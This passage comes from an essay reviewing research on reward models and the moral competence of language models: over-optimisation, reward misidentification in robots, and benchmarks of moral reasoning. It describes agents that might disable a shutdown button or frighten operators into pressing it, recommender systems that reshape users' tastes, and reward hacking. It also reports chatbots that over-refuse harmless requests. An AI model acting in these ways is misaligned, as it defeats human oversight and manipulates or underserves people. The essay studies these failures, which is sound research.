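The study attributes instability to features that predict people's choices in training but become unreliable when the wording changes. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features, to find those that react abnormally to the altered texts. Suppressing these features, or learning a correction to the score, substantially reduced the number of wrong preferences without retraining the reward model. But neither repair would turn the adding model into the multiplying one. The adding model could be perfectly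 stable, giving every paraphrase of a case the same score, and still score a solemn promise favourably when it was extorted.

Stability also differs from accuracy, since a model can be consistently wrong, or accurate on average but inconsistent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score how well a robot followed an instruction in a recording. When the instruction was rephrased to describe the goal instead of the action, or the reverse, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout changed their judgement between success and failure on more than half of the recordings. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much more stable.

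Moral judgements can be just as fragile. The Moral Machine, originally an experiment on people, asks whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, put its dilemmas to several language models and made changes that had nothing to do with who would die. This is how often four of the models changed their answers:

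| Change | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1" and "Case 2" become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| The two cases swap places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| The instruction becomes a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

Some answers would have changed anyway, because the researchers used a setting that makes models' answers partly random. The models are also old, and the largest was usually among the steadiest. Oh and Demberg found that models were accurate across different wordings when the scenario wasn't a dilemma, so the instability may be worst where considerations are closely balanced.

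Their most useful finding concerns an earlier study by Takemoto, which had reported that language models share many human preferences in these dilemmas. In that study's scenarios, the option that favoured the larger group was "Case 1" about three-quarters of the time, and so was the option that favoured pets over humans. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour both saving more lives and saving pets over people. Researchers need to check that a fact affects a model's answer at all before asking whether the model treats it as a reason or a precondition.

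### When a few words should change the verdict

A model that ignored every change to a scenario would pass every test of stability, so we also need to know whether verdicts change when they should. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and altered a few words in each to change its meaning. They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four language models.

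On the original scenarios, the correlation between people's average ratings and the models' was between 0.97 and 0.99, which is about as good as behavioural fidelity gets. On the new versions it was between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average ratings moved by 2.20 points per scenario, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42 and those of the most responsive model by 1.25. Here are some of the changes:

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
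|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release prisoners who were wrongfully → rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Giving someone a coat when it was cold → warm | 3.09 → 1.41 | 3.04 → 3.50 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Schröder and colleagues conclude that these models generalise to texts with similar words rather than similar meanings. This fits most of the table, but some of the scenarios were very strange. One described closing a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", which a model could treat as a mistake, although the instructions said that odd wording was deliberate. People also disagreed more about many of the new versions. All four models predate 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

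The result still matters for the deflationary view, because it shows that a very high correlation can be a poor predictor of performance on slightly different cases. One of the four models, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its correlation with people on the new scenarios was 0.61, while ordinary Llama's was 0.64. Training on more human responses didn't help here, though it might have if the responses had been to pairs of scenarios like these.

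The prisoner scenario is the closest to a precondition. That a campaign would free someone counts strongly in its favour if the person is innocent, but people seem to think it counts for little or nothing if the person is guilty. The beard scenario instead changes the purpose that made the act wrong. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed in either case. The wrongful conviction had almost no effect on the rating in this comparison, so the model can't have treated the conviction as a reason instead of a precondition.

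## Does a value model with the wrong structure fail when its score is maximised?

In the tests described so far, a researcher chose the cases and the value model scored them. When a system maximises a model's score, its search selects the cases that score highest. Some score highly because they are good and others because the model overrates them.

Suppose a model ranks 10,000 possible answers as people would, except that it puts one terrible answer at the top. Only one in 5,000 pairs of answers includes the terrible one, so the model agrees with people on at least 99.98% of pairs. But a system that picks the highest-scoring answer will always pick the terrible one.

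Most errors do less damage. Suppose each score is the answer's true value plus an unrelated error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. A wider search then still finds better answers, but on average their true lead over a typical answer is half what their scores suggest. Maximising becomes harmful when a wider search reaches unusual cases where the errors are larger. A model with the wrong structure can easily make such errors. For example, the more solemn an extorted promise is, the more the additive model overrates it.

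*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) about when it is completely safe to maximise a proxy, a score that stands in for the true one. Apart from trivial cases, the two scores must rank every possible way of behaving in the same order if raising the proxy score is never to lower the true one. Few learned models will meet that standard, so we need to know how bad the failures are and how hard a system has to search to reach them.

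### Three robots that learned the wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, were the first to systematically study *reward misidentification*, which means learning a reward that predicts held-out preferences well but leads to bad behaviour when maximised. They used three simulated robots: one had to reach a target with its arm, one to feed a person with a spoon, and one to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

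Each simulation came with a true reward. The researchers trained an expert robot on it and then recorded the expert with varying shares of its actions replaced by random ones. They used the true reward to decide which recording was better in every pair of 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 preferences. A neural network learned a reward from these preferences, and the researchers tested it on 1,770 pairs of other recordings. They then trained a new robot to maximise the learned reward.

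| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

A robot could also fail because training didn't find behaviour that scores well on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues ruled this out by scoring both robots with both rewards. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored higher than the expert on that reward (277 against 124) but lower on the true reward (−27 against 129). The other tasks showed the same pattern.

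The feeding robot's mistake is easy to describe. The true reward penalises the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from the front, and there the network could do just as well by using the *signed* distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. In a simplified version, the two rewards are:

| Position of the spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
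|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

So the robot learned to move the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't solve this, because the position of the spoon is relevant. The network used a relevant input in the wrong way, as the additive model does with duress. The reaching robot instead folded its arm and spun, because fast rotation happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the recordings. Removing the inputs irrelevant to the true reward improved its performance a great deal.

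The scratching task comes closest to a test of preconditions. Touching the itch counts as scratching only if the tool has moved far enough since the last contact and isn't pressing too hard. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to determine this, but it failed even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. When the researchers added one input indicating whether the robot had scratched, performance rose sharply. They suspect that the network had learned simple correlations that hold throughout a recording, rather than facts that matter only in certain contexts. Its sensitivity to each input stayed roughly constant when it should have changed with the situation.

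This is some of the best evidence for the structural view, but the extra input gave the network the answer to the hard part of the problem, which is more help than a label saying which facts were preconditions would have been. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.

More data helped the feeding robot, which succeeded 5.7% of the time after 780 preferences, 43.7% after 7,140 and 60.3% after 52,326, but the scratching robot never got beyond 1.3%. In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, the network trained on the most data correctly preferred the expert. Misidentification seems to be dangerous mainly when the true rule is complicated or the data leave out some cases that distinguish it from a simpler one.

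Accuracy did not reliably predict which rewards were safe. When the researchers added noise to the preferences, some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. A larger network also matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on behaviour like that in the recordings, but less closely on the behaviour the trained robot then produced.

### How far can a language model be pushed?

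Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a similar effect in language models. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised against the small models more and more strongly and scored the results with the large one. They found *over-optimisation*, in which the small models' scores kept rising while the large model's scores rose at first and later fell.

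One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a system generates *n* responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. To compare this with reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved the system from its original behaviour, using a quantity called KL divergence. For best-of-*n* it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 when n is 16 and 5.9 when n is 1,000. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true gain from best-of-*n* follows

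gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest when d is α/2β and has disappeared when d is twice that.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the amount of preference data, and Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. They prove, for a simplified setting, that

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible responses, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a prompt. The highest of *m* independent draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log m) above the average when *m* is large. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so a system can't reliably choose well among more than 2M responses.

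Because of the logarithm, adding data raises this limit slowly. If p is 1, the gain is at most 4.7σ with 30,000 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. In experiments with a judge of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the predicted form of the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains.

The proof applies to any reward model, whatever its structure, but it assumes a simplified setting in which the quality of each response is independent of every other's. In that setting, learning everything about one extorted promise wouldn't help a model judge the next. The right structure is useful because real cases share rules, so the proof doesn't show that structure is irrelevant. The experiments are more worrying for the deflationary view, because real reward models can generalise from one text to another, and extra comparisons still helped about as little as the theory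 predicts.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

If a reward model only needed to match human judgements, the most accurate reward models should produce the best language models. Whether they do depends on how researchers measure accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports training the same language model with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on a multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the quality of the trained models, while accuracy on a benchmark called CARE explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly reports that its own benchmark correlates with the quality of the trained model much better than others do.

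The method of optimisation matters too. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward model's benchmark score strongly predicted its performance in best-of-*n* sampling. In reinforcement learning, the results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family.

This gives the deflationary view some support. It suggests that accuracy is informative when the test cases are well chosen, and no one had to look inside the models to choose them. But developers only learned which benchmarks were informative by training language models and seeing the results, which is the expensive step that a benchmark is supposed to replace.

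An accurate reward model can also train a model poorly for reasons unrelated to structure. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*). Suppose one reward model scores three likely responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502, and another scores them −0.5, 0 and 0.5. If the order is right, both are perfectly accurate, but the first gives training almost no signal because its scores barely differ. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores raised to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

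They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training with a very inaccurate one whose scores are more spread out. The same reward model can suit one language model and not another, because the spread of its scores depends on which responses the language model is likely to give. These findings concern the speed of training. A weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training therefore isn't by itself evidence that the reward model has the wrong structure.

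Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *R-Align*, a study of reward models that write out a rationale before choosing between two responses. Two of these models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. When the researchers used each to train a language model, both language models' reward scores rose steadily. But the one trained with Qwen3-14B got better at its tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

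A reward model can make the right choice for a bad reason. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The better response is the kinder one, but a reward model prefers it because it has bullet points. A language model that maximises such a reward model's score may learn to write more bullet points. On one benchmark, the reward model RRM-32B gave an unsound rationale for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for another reward model, Qwen3-14B.

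Across the reward models they tested, Lai and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained language model. When they counted a choice as correct only if the rationale was also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. But these figures come from a handful of models, several of which the researchers had themselves trained to give better rationales. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference rationales and graded the answers against them. The errors also mostly seem to involve irrelevant features such as formatting, so the result is weak evidence about preconditions.

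### When an agent can bring about the precondition

Preconditions create an additional problem if the agent can change them. A model that rewards kept promises correctly ranks keeping a promise above breaking it, but it also gives an agent a motive to make promises. The same can happen with people's preferences. An article being gossip is a reason to recommend it only if the reader likes gossip, and a recommender system can affect what people like through what it shows them.

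Suppose a reader rates serious reports 6 and gossip 2, but after a week of reading gossip she rates gossip 9 and reports 3 from then on. A system that recommends reports for ten weeks scores 60. One that recommends gossip scores 2 in the first week and 9 in each of the other nine, for a total of 83. Even if the system's value model predicted her rating perfectly every week, maximising the total would lead the system to change her tastes.

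In a formal analysis of this problem, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that standard methods assume people's preferences are fixed, and can therefore reward an AI system for influencing people in ways they wouldn't want. One possible solution is to score everything by the person's initial preferences. In the example, gossip would then earn only 20 points over the ten weeks. But the same rule would penalise a tutor who helped a bored student come to enjoy mathematics. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of the system's goal and conclude that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

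Treating the preference as a precondition doesn't solve this. The system would get 0 points when the reader has no desire for something, 0 when she has the desire and satisfies it, and −1 when she has it and doesn't, which is the pattern that seemed right for promises. But this gives the system a motive to remove any desire that is difficult to satisfy, and someone with no ambitions would get the highest possible score. It is sensible to make fewer promises that you can't keep, but wanting less because a machine has trained you to is not obviously an improvement. The right scores therefore depend on which changes in a person's preferences are legitimate, and labelling the preference as a precondition doesn't answer that.

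The shutdown problem has the same form. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine an agent with a shutdown button that its operators can press. The agent should do its normal work unless someone presses the button, in which case it should shut down safely. An obvious design gives the agent one utility function for each case, and whether the button is pressed determines which one applies.

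Suppose the agent expects 10 points from working if nobody presses the button, and 4 from shutting down if somebody does. It gains 6 points by preventing the press, perhaps by disabling the button. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 15, the agent gains 5 points by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening the operators. This design is already gated, and it ranks the agent's options correctly both before and after a press. But it wrongly compares a world where someone presses the button with one where nobody does. As with promises, comparisons made separately within each situation can't reveal that mistake.

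Soares and colleagues examine a repair in which a button press earns the agent a bonus exactly equal to the difference, 6 points in the first example. The agent then has nothing to gain from causing or preventing a press. But it also has no reason to keep the button working, or to make sure that any new agents it builds will obey the button.

The repair also rewards the agent for getting the button pressed when its work is going to fail. With the bonus, the expected score of an early action equals the expected value of normal work *given that* nobody presses the button. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth 10 points or 0, so its expected value is 5. If the agent arranges for the operators to press the button whenever the project is going to be worth 0, the expected value given no press rises to 10, because the failures are no longer counted. Soares and colleagues concluded that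 no proposal they examined met all their requirements.

Defenders of the deflationary view could reply that developers should collect verdicts about whole histories, including ones in which the agent caused the button press. This is reasonable, because people can easily judge that tricking an operator into pressing a button is wrong. But an agent looking for ways to cause a press may find one that no training case resembles.

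### Finding the failures and retraining

Developers could search for flaws in a score before maximising it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) automates this search. The method starts with a language model that usually gives acceptable responses. As the model writes, the method considers the most likely next words and favours those that the reward model scores lowest. This should produce good responses that the reward model underrates. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, the method uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and favours the likely next words that score highest. It then adds both kinds of failure to the training data and retrains the reward model.

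The researchers describe this as adding 5% more examples, but their datasets grew by 10%, in one case from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. This is probably because they altered both responses in 5% of the pairs. The extra data made the reward model more robust, on average, to changes such as padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words. Its accuracy on unaltered examples fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, but with 512 test examples either drop could be due to chance.

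The method gains a lot of robustness from a small amount of data, and no one had to say which facts were reasons. But it depends on a language model that already produces responses of a known quality. If that model also treats an extorted solemn promise as binding, the search won't expose the error. The tests covered superficial changes to the text, so they don't show whether retraining can correct how a model combines facts. Pathmanathan and Huang also acknowledge that finding every failure may be infeasible.

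Researchers can instead choose more informative comparisons from the start. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, using agents that carry a glass of water across a grid. The water ripples while the agent moves and becomes still when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to its goal and stops, still water predicts success, so a learned reward function might give the agent a high score for stopping anywhere.

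Their method selects the recordings whose judgements should most reduce the model's uncertainty. In a version of the task with lava to avoid, it achieved an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary training, mainly because fewer runs learned the wrong goal. Each average covers only five runs, and the researchers say the statistical evidence is "not particularly strong". The method selects only from existing recordings, so it can't get judgements on a situation that none of them contains.

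Retraining during optimisation avoids that limit, because the search produces the new cases. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. In each round, they took ten new recordings from the latest robot, added preferences about them, and briefly retrained both the reward and the robot. After 50 rounds, the learned reward was still accurate on test pairs, but the robot still performed badly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that retraining on fresh human feedback can slow over-optimisation in language models, but that each further round helps less.

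All of these methods also need someone to notice the failure or judge it correctly. That is easy when a robot is holding a spoon behind someone's head, but it would be much harder with an agent whose actions have effects that take months to appear.

### Ensembles and limits on the search

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately and combined, for example by using the lowest of their scores. It helps when the models make different mistakes, because a bad response then has to get a high score from all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Oprea and Bâra (2026) reach the same conclusion in their review of earlier work in *Preference learning in shades of gray*.

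The feeding robot shows why some errors would remain. If no recording shows the spoon behind the head, ten networks trained on those recordings might all learn the signed distance, and their agreement would be misleading because they share the same gap in their data. Including models that combine facts differently, such as one gated and one additive, should make the ensemble disagree, but the developer would then still be relying on the models' structure.

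Limiting the search is a simpler precaution. Aouad and colleagues suggest allowing a KL divergence of roughly log(pM) from a system's original behaviour, so that systems trained on more comparisons can move further. This prevents a system from optimising far beyond what its data can support, whatever mistakes the reward model makes.

However, a system can stay within a limit on KL divergence and still cause harm. If it originally gives a response with probability q, giving that response every time requires a divergence of log(1/q). With p equal to 1, a limit of log M therefore allows the system to always give a response that it originally gave once in M attempts. After 300,000 comparisons, that could be a response it used to give once in 300,000 attempts. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that writes summaries, but not for an agent that could disable its own off switch with one unusual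 action.

The limit must also be hard to evade. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise behaviour unlike the recordings and reduced the learned reward by a penalty based on the classifier's output. The robots performed even worse, apparently because they could now exploit errors in the classifier too. Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't have this weakness, since a system that generates 16 responses can choose only among those 16, but it loses any benefits a longer search would have brought.

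### Agents that do not maximise a grader's score

In *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022), Alex Turner argues against building agents whose goal is to find plans that a grader scores highly. Such an agent has a motive to look for plans that the grader overrates, and the more capable it is, the more of them it will find. The grader would have to be right about every plan the agent could think of, which Turner considers an unreasonable requirement.

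He thinks it is also unnecessary, because people with good values don't choose their actions this way. In an example from the same series of posts, one child cares about working hard, and another cares about how his mother would evaluate his work. Only the child who cares about the evaluation has any use for a trick that would fool her. The other child may misjudge some bizarre situation, but he has no motive to seek it out.

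If Turner is right, an agent's values could have flaws without leading to disaster. Someone who wrongly thinks that a solemn extorted promise is binding will make a mistake when such a promise comes up, but won't start extorting promises. Errors would then matter about as often as the cases occur, and accuracy on ordinary cases would again be a reasonable guide to how much harm the errors do. This is the most promising reply for the deflationary view, because it removes the pressure to seek out the rare cases that the agent's values get wrong.

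But developers still have to produce an agent like this, and they usually do so by reinforcing whatever behaviour a reward model scores highly. Nothing in Tien and colleagues' experiments suggests that the spinning robot had any concept of a grader or wanted a high score. Training made spinning more likely because spinning scored well. Turner's advice applies to how a finished agent chooses its plans, whereas here the search for high-scoring behaviour took place during training. An agent can also face the problem that Carroll and colleagues describe without maximising a grader's score. If it sincerely wanted its user to have what she wants, it would still need to know whether it may change what she wants.

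## Do current language models track reasons, or only verdicts?

Most reward models return only a number, so we can learn how they treat a fact only by changing it and seeing how the number changes. A chatbot can also explain its verdicts. It might advise the man to rake because he promised, and add that an extorted promise would have given him no reason to rake. But it could write this and still advise people to keep solemn promises that someone extorted from them.

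*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026, Nature) draws a related distinction between *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Behavioural fidelity measures only performance, and a model can perform well by imitating reasoning that it doesn't understand, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, explains that models have already seen the moral tests that experts devised for people, along with commentary on the answers.

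The authors argue for testing competence partly on practical grounds, because they think it "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Their position is close to the structural view but weaker, since it requires only that a verdict be based on the relevant facts, while the structural view requires each fact to be given its right role.

They propose adversarial tests to expose imitation and confirmatory tests to find evidence of competence. One adversarial test uses a sperm donation that resembles incest, and a model fails if it calls the donation wrong for reasons that apply only to typical cases of incest. Teaching slides on Moore and Gottlieb's article *Moral evaluations* include a similar pair of cases. An infertile man and his wife want a child, and the man's father offers to help. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks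 her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents.

Comparing the two versions comes fairly close to testing preconditions, because the second keeps the family relationship but removes facts that normally make it count against the act. However, the versions also differ in method, consent and secrecy all at once, so if a model condemns only the first, we can't tell which difference changed its verdict.

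Haas and colleagues also want researchers to vary many details of each question, some morally relevant and some not. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A model that passes this test distinguishes relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but it need not distinguish between two ways the party could matter. The party might cancel the usual reason against lying, or it might provide a stronger reason in favour. Either would change the verdict from "wrong" to "fine".

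### What researchers have measured

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Here is how many papers tested each ability:

| What the papers tested | Papers |
|---|---|
| Giving verdicts | 68 |
| Justifying verdicts | 33 |
| Giving consistent verdicts on similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
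| Picking out and weighing the relevant facts | 23 |
| Recognising when more information is needed | 3 |

In 52 of the papers, researchers scored verdicts by comparing them with a reference answer, usually from crowdworkers or experts. Almost all the papers used short descriptions with the irrelevant details already removed. By the survey's count, only one had models pick out the relevant details from a raw stream of information.

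Snoswell and colleagues object that some of the 23 papers on relevant facts never asked models to identify those facts, and only measured how verdicts changed when the scenario changed. But this indirect method is more useful for telling reasons from preconditions, because a model can name a fact that has no effect on its verdict. The table has no row for whether models can identify the role a fact plays.

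### Can models find the facts that matter?

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) split moral reasoning into five tasks. Six language models and a group of ordinary people read short stories and had to list the morally relevant facts, say how important each was, explain why it mattered, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would be useful. Other people then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

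In the first experiment, 590 assessors compared answers to 12 stories from published research. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any task. The second experiment used 12 new stories in which irrelevant details surrounded the relevant facts, and 586 assessors. The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, so we can convert their results into the chance that an assessor preferred a model's list of relevant facts to the human one:

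| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues call the change a "striking reversal", but most of the differences are modest. The comparison also favoured people slightly, because the researchers used the best of several human answers to each story but only the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else on any of the five tasks, so either the philosophers weren't better at moral reasoning or the assessors couldn't tell.

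In the second task, the models had to divide 100 points among the facts they had listed, which gave them little way to mark a fact as a precondition. Suppose a model gives 60 points to the promise and 40 to the absence of duress. If we read these as weights in a sum, the promise still counts for 60 when the neighbour extorted it, which is the additive model's mistake. The third task, explaining why each fact matters, let a model say that duress would cancel the promise. Only GPT-4o beat the human answers on that task in the first experiment, and no model differed significantly from them in the second. But the assessors judged only which explanations were better overall, so we don't know whether the humans or the models correctly separated reasons from preconditions.

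The philosopher Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the paper, now thinks its experiment was too small. In a 2026 essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he describes a follow-up with 1,000 generated cases. The models listed largely the same relevant facts whether or not the researchers added irrelevant details, distracting material or an unrelated chat transcript. Only a very small model, with half a billion parameters, did much worse. Lazar concludes that finding the relevant facts in a written story "seems solved", but he says the test may be too easy. It compares a model's lists only with one another, so a model that left out the same fact every time would still pass.

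### What does a good list of considerations show?

There is a similar disagreement about a larger benchmark, *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It scored models' reasoning on 1,000 moral scenarios against rubrics, which list the points that good reasoning should cover or avoid. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the rubrics' 23,018 criteria, each with a weight from −3 to +3 (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026). A language model then judged which criteria each piece of reasoning met.

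Models met more than 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes, but fewer than half of those about integrating different considerations. In one scenario, students rely too heavily on an AI chess tutor, but cutting its help could put them at a disadvantage in a tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the harm to learning but didn't consider it further, while GPT-5-mini weighed it against the disadvantage in the tournament. Both considerations are reasons, so a model could handle this conflict well and still misunderstand preconditions.

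Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark made models look worse than they are. The philosophers' task was to write a rubric, while the models' task was to write an open-ended analysis, which had no reason to mention everything in the rubric. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the scenarios. The table shows how well five of the models' rubrics and open-ended analyses covered the human criteria, as weighted percentages:

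| Model | Open-ended analysis | Model's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

They also judged that 44% of the human rubrics failed the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting these raised the models' scores by 18.4 percentage points on average. They then looked at 100 cases chosen because the human rubrics seemed to contain the most points that models had missed. The models' rubrics still contained 2.26 times as many unique considerations as the human ones.

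This is good evidence that the models know which considerations bear on a case. But an old model with 8 billion parameters covered more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its open-ended analyses were much worse. Either even small models know nearly all the relevant considerations, as Zhu and Lazar believe, or the measure is too lenient to distinguish between models. A long list has more chances to match a human criterion. The language model that judged the matches is also fallible, and scored 76% when the benchmark's developers tested it on a measure that gives equal weight to its "yes" and "no" decisions.

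A rubric could include preconditions. For the man's promise, a philosopher might write one criterion about the promise and another about the absence of threats. But the final score adds up the criteria, so a response that mentions both facts gets credit for both, even if it presents them as two separate reasons to rake. Coverage of 89% doesn't show how many of the matching criteria were about preconditions, or whether the model identified which reasons depended on them.

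*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (2026) reports that twelve leading models got low scores when asked to reconstruct a whole argument, but attributes much of the problem to the required output format and the way the task was framed. Even a perfect score might not show that a model separates reasons from preconditions. Dancy's own argument about the promise lists the absence of duress as a premise alongside the promise, so a model could reproduce every premise without knowing that only one of them is a reason.

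### Tests in which something defeats a reason

Some researchers have tested directly whether models can identify what would change a moral judgement. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) introduced a system that, before judging a situation, asks a question chosen so that its possible answers would strengthen or weaken the judgement. Human evaluators scored its questions 0.73 for producing answers that strengthen a judgement, but only 0.47 for producing answers that weaken one. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) extended the idea with a large dataset of everyday actions, contexts that make them more or less acceptable, and rationales for the difference. The dataset was too large for people to check every example, so the paper relied partly on a model trained to approximate human judgement.

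These projects come closer to testing preconditions because they are about what would overturn a verdict. But a judgement can weaken in different ways. A system that asks for more context might learn that the neighbour threatened the man, or that the man's daughter has broken her arm. Both facts weaken the case for raking, but only the threat cancels the promise. A system could do well by predicting the direction of each change without distinguishing a cancelled promise from an outweighed one.

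Lazar describes a more recent test, which he developed with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali in *Blind Refusal* (2026). A user asks a chatbot for help getting round a rule. In some cases the rule is unjust, absurd, or made by an institution with no authority to make it. In others there is a good case for making an exception. The researchers chose cases in which helping would harm nobody, and added control cases in which the chatbot should refuse.

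OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok often helped even when it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though all the models refused too often when the rule didn't deserve compliance.

A rule against doing something is normally a reason not to do it, and the rule-maker's authority is plausibly a precondition of that reason. A chatbot that defends an illegitimate rule as firmly as a legitimate one therefore treats the reason as if it had no precondition. This behaviour is some of the most direct evidence that models can get preconditions wrong. But when a sound rule allows an exception, the rule still counts for something and another reason outweighs it. A single refusal rate for both kinds of case wouldn't show whether a model can distinguish a reason that is outweighed from one that is cancelled because its precondition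 isn't met.

Lazar attributes the refusals to the training the models received after learning from general text, not to a lack of ability. If he is right, a chatbot could correctly identify a rule as having no authority and still refuse to help. We could test this by asking the chatbot whether the rule gives anyone a reason to comply, then comparing its answer with whether it helps.

### Naming a reason and being moved by it

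Lazar calls the ability to recognise and understand reasons *analytical* competence, and the disposition to act on them *practical* competence. Either can occur without the other. In Cushman, Young and Hauser's study, people's verdicts followed a distinction that they generally didn't mention. The usual worry about language models is the reverse, that they name reasons which don't affect their choices.

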